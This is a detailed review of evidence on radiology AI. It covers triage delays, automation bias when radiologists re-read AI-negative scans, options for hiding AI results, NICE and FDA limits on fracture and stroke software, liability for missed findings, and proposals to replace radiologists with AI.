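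The effect can be much smaller where the program analyzes only a small share of what the radiologists read. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined 11,252 CT scans of the lung arteries at an academic hospital. During working hours, the mean time to a first report on scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes after the hospital introduced AI. At nights, weekends and holidays, it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. They excluded another 5,327 scans because the recorded times had the report finished before the scan.

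Thompson and colleagues do not report how long AI-negative scans waited. Their averages cover all patients with a clot, so they combine any the AI missed with the larger number it moved forward. But the radiologists also read X-rays and many other examinations, and by the study's figures the AI would have flagged only about 0.5% of everything they read, so moving those scans forward can hardly have delayed the rest. The researchers' model also predicts that a fourth radiologist during working hours would have removed nearly all of the AI's benefit, because there would have been little queue left to reorder.

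In some hospitals, the AI only shows an alert on the radiologist's screen and doesn't reorder the queue. This avoids pushing AI-negative scans back, but it may not speed up the urgent ones. In Alabama, reports on scans with a bleed took 147.1 minutes on average before the program and 149.9 with it. Yee reports in *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* that the average report in Basel took 60 minutes before AI and 63 after, although staff told the emergency department about bleeds slightly sooner.

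These delays are small compared with those from a deferred over-read. Reading a missed bleed after 47 minutes instead of 40 probably does little extra harm. But if a scan is done at 10 pm and nobody reads it until 8 am, the ten-hour delay takes up most of the time in which treatment could have helped.

### Discharge on an AI-negative head CT is untested

No published study appears to have tested sending patients home on an AI-negative head CT before a radiologist has read it. Researchers in Geneva and at Northwell hid the program's results from the people treating the patients. The Würzburg team used old scans. Radiologists in Basel and Alabama read the scans as usual, with the program as an aid. Only three of the 16 studies that Agarwal and colleagues reviewed used AI in clinical practice, either to sort scans before a radiologist read them or to look for errors afterwards. The FDA clears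 such programs to help order the reading queue, not to rule out disease.

The earlier hypothetical example assumed that a head CT program would miss seven bleeds per 1,000 scans. The newer Siemens program missed about that many in Würzburg, while Aidoc's missed 25 per 1,000 in Geneva, where the trainees missed about six. Many of the patients with missed bleeds would have been too ill to go home, whatever the program's result.

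It would be more sensible to start a trial with people who seem well after a minor head injury. If 2% of them have a bleed, usually in one place, and the program performs as it did on such bleeds in Geneva, it would miss bleeds in about six of every 1,000 patients, and one in 150 of its negative results would be wrong. Even if 3,000 such patients went home and none died or was left disabled, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one per 1,000.

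## Whether the AI's answer influences the people meant to check it

Every scheme that sends patients home when the AI calls their scan normal relies on a radiologist to catch the program's misses later. That radiologist can usually see the program's answer. If automation bias makes the search less careful, the radiologist will miss some of the same fractures, and the hospital will have no sign that anything went wrong.

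According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so evidence from one kind of scan is only a rough guide to another.

### Agreement with the AI on lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) has the largest record of how radiologists respond to such a program. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, from an American health system. Eight sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and its answers were available for 53,880 of the scans. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. When the AI reported no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

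The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have gradually stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both possible and add that, in either case, a hospital's fear of lawsuits could push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI.

The low rate of disagreement with the AI's negative answers is weaker evidence than it seems that radiologists deferred to the AI. About a tenth of the scans showed a clot, and a meta-analysis cited in the study puts the sensitivity of such programs at 88%. At that sensitivity, about 1.3% of the AI's negative answers would be wrong, so a good radiologist who never saw the answers would still agree with nearly 99% of them. The radiologists reported a clot on 1.8% of the AI-negative scans (calculated from the study's totals). The published average disagreement rate is higher because it weights all radiologists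 equally, regardless of how many scans they read.

But the radiologists could still have deferred to the AI to some extent. Suppose they would have found a clot on 2.3% of the AI-negative scans without the AI, and found one on 1.8% with it. The line would look flat on a chart scaled to include a 30% rejection rate. Across some 48,000 AI-negative scans, that difference would leave about 240 patients with an undetected clot.

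Other figures from the study give mixed evidence on whether the AI influenced radiologists. They diagnosed a clot on 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after. If they had accepted every negative answer, the rate should have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points. They also contradicted negative answers as often at night as by day, although tired people might be expected to rely on the AI more. But the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the two diagnosis rates describe different patients. The median radiologist also contradicted fewer negative answers over the years. And the AI's alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, which gave radiologists a chance to form their own view first, whereas in a deferred over-read the answer is available from the start.

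Three kinds of data would help to tell the explanations apart. The easiest to get would come from running the program on scans taken before its introduction, as the researchers in Budapest did with fractures. This would show how often radiologists found clots on AI-negative scans when they could not know the AI's answer. For stronger evidence, the hospitals could hide the answer on randomly chosen scans and compare the results. Experts could also re-read scans that both the AI and the radiologist had called negative. The existing follow-up can't replace such a review, because only 3.5% of the patients both had cleared were scanned again within 30 days, and a clot on the second scan could be new. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction to estimate the AI's causal effects, including on deaths.

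The abstract reports no change in mortality, but the detailed figures do not quite support this. The share of patients who died within 30 days of the scan rose from 4.34% before the AI to 5.13% after, a difference more than five times its standard error. Mortality at 90 days rose from 7.05% to 7.73%. At one year it was 11.71% before and 11.84% after, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

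The AI probably did not cause the rise in mortality. More than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with under 10% of those who get treatment, so missing a clot raises that patient's risk of death by roughly 20 percentage points. To raise overall mortality by 0.79 points, radiologists would have had to start missing clots in about four of every 100 patients, or a third of all those with clots, and the diagnosis rate would have dropped sharply. Covid-19 and the larger share of emergency patients are more plausible causes. But the mortality figures offer little reassurance about missed clots, because 240 extra misses would have raised mortality by only about 0.1 points, which is too little to detect in this data.

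### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

In an experiment, researchers know what is on the image and can choose the AI's answer. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with chest X-rays, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first reading was without AI. For the later ones, the researchers supplied invented answers that the radiologists believed came from real programs, and for four of the cancers the answer was a false "normal".

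Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. When shown a false "normal" result, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. They missed the fewest cancers when the supposed program drew a box on each X-ray it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes.

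These percentages are imprecise because each comes from only 20 readings, with five radiologists each reading four cancers. The confidence interval for the 2.7% runs from 0.4% to 16%. About one in ten of the invented "normal" answers was wrong, roughly three times the usual rate for limb programs. In a hospital, a radiologist sees many more correct "normal" answers before a wrong one, and may trust the program more by then. But a hospital radiologist also knows that a real patient could be harmed.

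Experience seems to help radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A wrong grade can be too high or too low, so these results do not isolate the effect of a false "normal". In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but that experiment tested only false alarms, which a reader can check by looking at the marked spot.

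A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these or none. Among the conditions that patients had but the AI judged wrongly, clinicians left 31% untreated without AI and 41% untreated when they saw the AI's wrong answer. Few if any of these clinicians were radiologists, and they could check the AI's answer against laboratory results and a medical history. Still, ten percentage points is probably a better estimate of the effect than Bernstein's 18 to 30, because it rests on far more people and cases.

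Breast screening is the closest parallel to an over-read, because a second radiologist checks what a first reader has already marked. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. In 52 of the second readings, the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in 20 of those (38%). This is close to the rate in the English chest X-ray trial, in which human readers flagged two in five of the lung cancers that the AI had called normal.

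The second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so nobody knows how many of the 52 they would have found unaided. Some of those cancers were probably hard to see. The radiologists were about twice as likely to correct an AI's mistake as a colleague's, and telling them who had read first raised the share of examinations with a correction from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the extra scrutiny of the AI mainly removed false alarms. Clearly labelling a negative answer as the AI's is sensible and costs nothing, but it would probably not recover many missed findings. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the program.

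### How long radiologists look at an AI-negative scan

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured how long 11 radiologists took to read 18,680 chest X-rays during four months of ordinary work. They could see the AI's answer for two of those months but not for the other two. When the AI had found nothing, they spent an average of 10.8 seconds on an X-ray if they could see its answer and 13.1 seconds if they couldn't. When the AI had found something, seeing its answer made no difference to the reading time.

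The radiologists treated AI-negative X-rays differently. This doesn't show that they missed more, because the 2.3-second difference could have been second glances at healthy lungs. Eye-tracking hasn't settled the question either. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot, found that a program's marks changed how much of a chest X-ray readers searched, but in the opposite direction from an earlier study of mammograms.

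*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a head CT study in which radiologists took about a minute longer on scans where the program had missed a bleed. This seems to contradict the idea that a false "normal" makes people look less. However, the researchers relied on the radiologist's own report to decide whether there was a bleed, so the extra minute describes only cases in which the radiologist reported the bleed despite the program's answer.

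### Fractures in Budapest and head CT in England

Radiologists in Budapest who used BoneView, a real fracture-detection program, ignored it more than they deferred to it. Gurabi and colleagues also ran BoneView on X-rays the radiologists had read before they could consult it, which shows what the radiologists missed without its help. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's sensitivities.

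| Fractures | November 2023, no AI | February 2024, AI optional |
|---|---|---|
| All | 621 | 567 |
| Found only by the AI | 63 | 57 |
| Found only by the radiologist | 71 | 37 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 0 |

The 57 fractures that the radiologists left out in February were 11% of those the AI had correctly found. In November, when they could not see the AI's marks, they had missed 12% of its correct finds, so making the AI available barely reduced the share they missed.

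The figures for fractures the AI missed are more reassuring for an over-read. The radiologists found 71 of 76 in November and all 37 in February, so there is no sign that BoneView's false negatives led them to miss fractures. However, the hospital did not record who had looked at the AI's answer, so some radiologists may not have seen it. The February figure also rests on only 37 fractures, so the radiologists' true miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

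The true figure may be above zero, because a single specialist decided what counted as a fracture and could have missed some too. The AI's own sensitivity also rose from 87.8% to 93.5% between the two periods. Gurabi and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in the AI, but they describe no change to the software. More likely, the February fractures were easier to see or the specialist judged them differently.

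In the Oxford-led study *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested staff who might have to act on a head CT before a radiologist reports it. They recruited 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers. Each read 150 scans without AI, then read them again with Qure.ai's program qER after a two-week break. Two neuroradiologists had found a critical abnormality, such as a bleed, a stroke or a skull fracture, in 98 of the scans.

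With AI, the readers' sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans they caught) rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity (the share of normal scans they correctly called normal) fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Their overall ability to tell abnormal scans from normal ones did not change significantly. They had mostly become readier to call a scan abnormal. Emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about the same as that of radiologists working without AI. Radiographers recognised more strokes with AI but still did not match the other groups.

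The program did not help readers find the types of bleed that it often missed. At its default settings, it detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The readers' unchanged average sensitivity for these bleeds could conceal harm from false negatives, because readers may have found more of the bleeds that the program flagged and fewer of those it missed. The company that makes the program funded the study through an NHS award and employed some of the researchers.

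The study supports using AI to help emergency clinicians at night, though with more false alarms. It provides no evidence that these clinicians can be relied on to overrule the AI when it misses a bleed.

### What it costs to keep the over-read independent

Hospitals can limit the AI's influence in at least three ways. They can hide its answer until the radiologist has read the scan, show it only when it disagrees with the radiologist's reading, or hide it for a rotating sample of scans.

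Hiding the AI's answer adds little reading time. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the AI saved about 7.8 hours across all 18,680 chest X-rays in the reading-time study. If limb X-rays also took 2.3 seconds longer each, hiding the answer would add about 26 minutes for the 686 AI-negative patients in the earlier example with 30% fractures. Of those patients, 21 have a missed fracture. If hiding the answer raised the share of these fractures that radiologists found by ten percentage points, in line with Jabbour's experiment, the over-read would catch about two more. Catching two more fractures is worth half an hour of a radiologist's time, even though the estimate relies on data from chest X-rays and from clinicians on hospital wards.

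The radiologist should still see the AI's answer after reading the scan, or the hospital will miss the fractures that only the AI finds. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several CT studies in which radiologists took longer but performed slightly better when they saw a program's marks only after their own reading.

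In a Turkish experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency doctors judged 20 chest X-rays before and after seeing the AI's marks. At first they recognised 54.8% of the small pneumothoraces. After the marks appeared, they had either recognised the pneumothorax or asked for a CT in 85.0% of these cases. The AI was right on every X-ray, so the experiment didn't test whether the doctors would reject a wrong answer.

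People can also abandon a correct first reading after seeing the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students. A hospital that shows the AI's answer after the first reading should save that reading and ask for a reason before anyone deletes a finding from it.

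Switching off the display may not hide the AI's answer. A radiologist can guess what the AI found if the referral says the patient went home, or if the worklist puts uncertain cases first, as Vestfold's does. Mixing all the scans in one list would remove the second clue, but the uncertain cases would then wait longer.

Hiding only some of the answers can backfire. In another part of their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues withheld the AI's wrong predictions and told the clinicians that the AI was leaving the decision to them. The clinicians left 42% of the real conditions untreated, as many as when they saw the wrong answer. They may have taken the missing answer to mean that nothing was there. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the miss rate was only two percentage points higher than without AI. Hospitals should therefore hide every answer or none, and train staff in what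 a missing answer means.

Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the radiologist would keep the first reading independent and spare the radiologist a second look at most scans. This could recover fractures like the 57 in Budapest. But on a scan the AI has called normal, they can disagree only if the radiologist has found something, so the alert could only lead the radiologist to drop a finding. For these scans, the radiologist's finding should lead directly to a recall, or a second radiologist should decide without knowing which reader was the AI.

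The main drawback is the extra reviews. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs read 3,902 head CTs. All five called 3,517 negative, and the other 385, about one in ten, went to a further review. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, or one for every 16 scans reviewed. A hospital with a single program would have fewer scans to review but would probably find fewer bleeds. It also would not learn of any bleed that both the program and the radiologist missed.

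Hiding the AI's answer for a rotating sample is the least disruptive option, and the reading-time study shows that software can do it automatically. The hospital would compare how often radiologists report a finding on AI-negative scans when the answer is visible and when it is hidden. If they report fewer when it is visible, they are probably deferring to the AI, although someone has to check that the extra findings in the hidden group are real.

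Hiding the AI's answer for one group of patients measures the problem more than it solves it, because only that group gets an independent reading. It also takes many scans. Suppose radiologists report a fracture on 3.0% of AI-negative X-rays with the answer hidden and on 2.4% with it visible. The AI's answer would then be making them miss one in five of the fractures they would otherwise catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a hospital would need about 11,400 AI-negative X-rays in each group. That would take about a year and a half at Vestre Viken's volume, and smaller hospitals would have to pool their results.

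For limb and chest X-rays that a radiologist reads days later, it seems best to hide all the AI's answers until the radiologist has saved a first reading, provided that patients whose cases are uncertain are not sent home in the meantime. The argument is strongest for chest X-rays, where human readers catch fewer of the AI's misses. For head CT at night, though, an alert about a bleed is useful only if it reaches a radiologist at once. A hospital could leave the AI's answers visible overnight, then hide them and the night's provisional report from whoever rereads the scans in the morning.

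## What NICE guidance and US device labels allow

A hospital can decide when its radiologists see the AI's result, but it has less freedom over whether a person must look at the scan at all. NICE in England and the FDA in the United States both assume that a trained clinician will look at the image, whatever the AI finds. Neither has approved sending patients home on a negative AI result alone, but hospitals can gradually start doing so without openly breaking a rule.

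### NICE's conditions for four fracture programs

In January 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* recommended four programs for urgent care in the NHS. Hospitals may use Rayvolve and TechCare Alert for patients of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture for those aged two and over. NICE (2025) has since renumbered the guidance from HTE20 to HTG739 without changing its content.

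The recommendation is temporary. The programs need regulatory approval, including a set of NHS checks on digital products. Their makers must arrange studies to fill the gaps in the evidence, and NICE wants them to confirm every year that this work is on track. NICE may withdraw the guidance if the companies don't meet the conditions. After a two-year period that ends in January 2027, it will decide whether hospitals can use the programs routinely, but the large British trial of RBfracture began recruiting only in January 2026.

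NICE considered 16 studies. In a key study of BoneView, emergency doctors detected 61% of fractures without the program and 74% with it. Clinical experts told the committee that staff in real departments do better than the unaided readers in such studies, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. None of the studies took place in British urgent care, and most used past X-rays, which the doctors typically read without seeing the patient or the notes.

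The evidence NICE wants from the companies includes how missed fractures affect patients and the NHS, whether AI changes treatment, how often the software fails, and whether clinicians overlook other conditions when they use AI to look for fractures. NICE assessed the programs only as aids to a clinician, so it did not ask how many patients are harmed after going home based on the AI's answer.

When NICE consulted on the draft, the Mid Yorkshire NHS Trust suggested something close to the Vestfold scheme: GPs could send patients straight for an X-ray, and those without a fracture could go home from the radiology department with advice. NICE answered in its published replies, *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*, that direct GP referrals to centres outside urgent care were beyond the scope, as was AI working alone. A hospital therefore cannot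 cite the guidance as approval for such a scheme.

NICE rates the clinical risk as low because healthcare professionals still decide on treatment and a radiologist or reporting radiographer can catch what the AI missed. According to BBC News' *AI to help doctors spot broken bones on X-rays*, NICE said at the draft stage that a radiologist would always review the images. In the final guidance, it wrote that a radiologist or reporting radiographer "usually" makes the definitive report. "Usually" is more accurate, since thousands of chest X-rays in Portsmouth had no formal review, but it weakens the argument that the risk is low.

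NICE compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, and the reasoning still holds for that comparison. Patients in both groups wait equally long for the over-read, so the wait is not an added risk of using AI. The reasoning does not apply to patients whom radiographers send home without a hospital doctor or nurse examining them, as at Vestre Viken.

### When the report comes after the patient has left

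NICE's older fracture guideline still applies alongside its AI guidance, so the definitive report should still be ready before the patient leaves, which NICE calls hot reporting. But NICE says in the AI guidance that this is "not always possible". In its replies, NICE says it is "rarely possible" and gives that as the reason for not comparing AI with hot reporting.

The Royal Osteoporosis Society had asked for that comparison, to find out whether an immediate report from a trained person would be safer or more effective than AI. The Society and College of Radiographers offered indirect evidence from a consultant radiographer who had reviewed 37,000 audited reports by reporting radiographers. The reporting radiographers' mean sensitivity was 98% and their mean specificity was 99%. Those figures come from audits of routine work, not a test on the same X-rays as an AI, so they may overstate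 the radiographers' accuracy. They are still well above the 92% that Sukhbaatar and colleagues pooled for commercial programs, which suggests that NICE left out the strongest alternative.

A late report also does less to limit the harm from a missed fracture. Clinical experts told the committee that if treatment for a broken wrist starts two weeks late, new bone may already have formed and the patient may need a different kind of operation. A missed ankle fracture may need surgery as well as a cast. NICE used these examples to argue that its economic model undervalued AI, because in the model a missed fracture caused only pain until the patient came back two to four weeks later. But the examples apply equally to fractures the AI misses. If the over-read comes two weeks later, the simpler treatment may no longer be possible.

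NICE guidelines are not law, and many hospitals send patients home before the report. This practice still departs from the guideline, and the AI guidance adds no exception for it.

### What an American triage clearance covers

The FDA clears most radiology AI through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its program is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance applies to the uses on the label. Triage software, a common category, notifies clinicians of scans that may be urgent. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, such a program does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". According to the FDA's product classification, the program provides no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification.

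A triage clearance thus covers bringing a scan forward. It does not cover treating the scans left behind as normal.

On 3 March 2026, for example, the FDA cleared Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise (K253818) to look for strokes caused by blocked arteries on plain head CT scans. Under the label, which the consultancy Innolitics has republished in full, staff should not use the results alone to make clinical decisions or rule out findings. If the program sends no notification, they should not assume that the patient has had no stroke, and they should still order any further scans the symptoms call for.

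The company's test results explain the caution. On past scans from five US hospital sites, the program detected 78.1% to 89.2% of the strokes it was designed to detect, depending on the threshold and CT slice thickness, so it missed about 11% to 22%. It is not designed to detect strokes in the brainstem or lacunar strokes, which are small and lie deep in the brain.

According to the label, Annalise never lowers a scan's priority in the queue. But a scan still waits longer when others move ahead of it, as happened in the same developer's Australian study.

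### AI results on the emergency doctor's phone

A label limits what a company may claim for its program, but US law generally lets doctors use a cleared device in other ways. Practice can therefore move away from the label without anyone deciding that it should.

Giving the results to more people makes this easier. In October 2026, AZmed (2026) announced that its X-ray programs AZtrauma and AZchest were available through RapidAI's platform, which more than 2,500 hospitals use. Radiologists get the results in their reading software, and emergency doctors and orthopaedic teams get them in a mobile app. The AZtrauma label, also on Innolitics, names emergency physicians as well as radiologists as users, so seeing the results in the app is not in itself off-label. But the labelled use is to help find fractures, joint effusions and dislocations "during the review of radiographs", so the doctor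 should be looking at the X-ray.

If the app shows no fracture for a man with a sore ankle at night, a doctor following the label examines him and checks the X-ray before accepting the AI's result. Discharging him on the app's result alone would not follow the label, although the notes could look identical in both cases. AZmed does not recommend discharging patients this way, and its announcement gives no figures on what doctors do after seeing a result. The risk comes from convenience, because "no fracture" is much easier to read on a phone than a faint crack in the bone.

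Another problem with chest X-rays is that AZchest covers only five findings, so a patient with an empty result could still have a broken rib or air leaking from a burst bowel. The FDA (2026) cleared it in August as software for detection and diagnosis. According to Innolitics, AZmed's separate label for chest triage describes a passive tool that doesn't alert health professionals directly, and this label also excludes stand-alone use.

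The FDA has shown little confidence that users will notice when a program goes wrong. In April 2026, it refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe. The FDA replied that the program's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. It added that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of program on hold at some point, for reasons including problems with performance testing or results. If radiologists cannot be relied on to notice such faults, an emergency doctor with a phone is even less likely to notice them.

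### No sign of an American rule-out clearance

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any radiology program to rule out disease. An exception would be easy to miss, because *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (Innolitics, 2026) counts 59 radiology authorisations in that quarter alone. But neither of two recent decisions allows a program to rule out disease. The chest X-ray program described in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) detects and marks suspected abnormalities. Neuropacs, which classifies MRI patterns associated with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, may only supplement a neurological assessment.

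Programs that draft whole reports may test this limit next. In June 2026 the FDA gave a Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but it is not a clearance. Emergency doctors would be tempted to act on a draft that reads "normal" if their hospital showed it to them before a radiologist had signed it.

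American radiologists have opposed a rule-out category before. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to wait before developing a regulatory route for programs that identify normal examinations or rule out critical diseases. They argued that no research-based criteria ensured that such programs would work from one hospital to the next. The organisations have a professional interest, but RBfracture's uneven results at three European hospitals suggest that their objection is reasonable.

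### BoneView's European status and what it leaves to the radiographer

Europe lets companies sell AI that reports normal scans by itself. ChestLink, for example, has a CE mark for this use. BoneView's approval is narrower. Severinsen and colleagues write that it covers decision support but excludes autonomous decisions. A hospital that let BoneView alone decide who goes home would be using it outside its certified use.

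Vestre Viken and Vestfold formally stay within that limit because a radiographer makes the decision. In practice, there can be little difference between the radiographer deciding and the program deciding, since radiographers at Bærum let most of the program's wrong answers through. The approval does not specify how long the radiographer must look at the image or how much training they need. A radiographer who has been taught to assess limb X-rays and feels free to keep a patient is making a decision, but one who approves each negative answer at the end of a 60-patient shift is mostly passing on BoneView's decision.

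Vestre Viken plans to leave some AI-negative X-rays without a radiologist's report. For that, either a reporting radiographer would have to take over the definitive reading, or the program would probably need approval for autonomous use. Extensive changes to BoneView would also require new CE marking.

A program's European risk class is a poor guide to how well it works. The four programs that NICE recommended are in class IIa. A fifth, Qure.ai's qMSK, is in the stricter class IIb, but NICE restricted it to research after finding no studies that compared clinicians with and without it. Programs that detect many findings still need a human reader. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European class IIb certification for a program that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. An AI-negative scan is much more likely to be normal when the program checks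 for so many findings, but the physician still has to review the complete scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act will add further duties. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside certification, as class IIa devices do. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these rules to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028. A hospital signing a contract now should confirm which date applies. Under the rules, hospitals will have to assign oversight of such programs to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and those people should be aware of automation bias. That would make it harder to give radiographers the decision without training them for it. The existing limits on BoneView's use apply regardless of the date.

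### Who may be liable for a miss

After a patient has been harmed, labels and guidelines help to show what a careful hospital or company would have done. The law differs between countries, but a patient claiming negligence generally has to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm.

| Who | What could count against them |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Unsafe discharge rules, no deadline for the over-read, a failed recall |
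| Clinician who discharges the patient | Not looking at the X-ray, or dismissing signs of injury because the AI found nothing |
| Radiologist or reporting radiographer | Missing what a competent reader would have reported, or not passing it on |
| Developer | A defective program, or misleading claims about what it can do |

Suppose the X-ray of the woman's injured wrist shows a fracture. BoneView marks the X-ray negative, the radiographer agrees, and the woman goes home on Friday. The radiologist overlooks the fracture on Monday, and six weeks later she needs an operation that a cast would have prevented. If a cast on Monday would have been soon enough, Friday's mistake did no lasting damage and her claim depends on Monday's reading. If instead the radiologist reads the X-ray correctly but three weeks late, the delay did the damage, and the hospital has to explain why it set no deadline.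 A bleed inside the skull may do all its harm before the radiologist reads the scan, in which case a claim would depend on the decision to discharge the patient.

The hospital will often be legally responsible for all of these, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. That may change if the hospital buys the over-read from an outside company. In Norway and Denmark, public schemes compensate many patients without proof that a particular person was at fault.

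NICE states that its guidance does not override the responsibility of individual professionals, and it expects hospitals to have arrangements for authorising and monitoring new devices. So a clinician could not defend a careless discharge just by pointing to the recommendation or the AI's answer. But it would be unfair to put most of the blame on a radiographer who had followed a written rule. If a patient in Vestfold came to harm after going home at night with an uncertain result, the rule would be more obviously at fault than the radiographer.

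Developers can cite a device's label in their defence. If Harrison.ai were sued over a stroke its software had not flagged, it could point to its warning that the absence of a notification does not rule out a stroke. That defence would be weaker if the company knew that its customers routinely acted on negative results, or encouraged them to. Under new EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a developer can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. Courts will also consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the software. Even so, a patient would struggle to show that a program was defective merely because it missed her fracture, if its miss rate was no higher than the developer had disclosed.

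### The argument for AI-only reading

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, wants the regulations changed. In March 2026 he told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his proposal, in which AI would read first and radiologists would check only the scans it flagged. Katz expects major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea "a game-changer".

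The argument was met with scorn, but it has some merit. If radiologists read the scans weeks late or never, as happened in Portsmouth, they aren't protecting patients either. And AI saves radiologists little time as long as they read every scan it calls normal, as Vestre Viken found.

However, the accuracy figure offered in support does not apply to emergency care. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the panel that the AI it uses is better than people at finding breast cancer. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that remark to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about three times in 10,000. As with pneumothorax, the rate is low mainly because the disease is rare. If six in 1,000 screened women have cancer, three misses in 10,000 correspond to a sensitivity of about 95%.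 With the same sensitivity in a clinic where 30% of patients have a fracture, more than 200 in every 10,000 negative results would be wrong.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied, without giving figures, that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The warning is easy to defend for head CT, where Aidoc's program missed 16% of bleeds in Geneva. It is probably overstated for limb X-rays, since most missed fractures do little lasting damage, but the figures on missed fractures come from hospitals where someone read the image later. The Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's own hospitals, supports AI that strengthens physicians' judgement but not AI that replaces it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that replacement would move the risk to patients, which is a fair description of what happens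 when AI misses a finding and nobody reads the scan again.

Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, radiology staff cost less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion annual budget, and the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing every radiologist would save under $92 million a year, less than 8% of that deficit, before paying for the AI. Reading only the AI-negative X-rays costs a fraction of this, so dropping the over-read would save little.

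Some hospitals may be unable to read every scan promptly, even with enough money, because they can't fill their radiologist posts. In England, one such post in eight was vacant when NICE published its draft, according to BBC News. Katz's proposal makes most sense in these hospitals, for scans where the AI's misses are both rare and slow to do harm. Emergency head CTs meet neither condition, and limb X-rays at the ordinary thresholds don't meet the first.

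## How hospitals can audit AI-negative scans

An AI's miss rate depends on the hospital's patients, equipment and software version, so each hospital has to measure its own rate to know whether it is low enough. An audit of AI-negative scans must establish how many contained a finding the AI missed, how long passed before a radiologist read them, whether the patients who needed recalling came back, and whether the delay harmed anyone.

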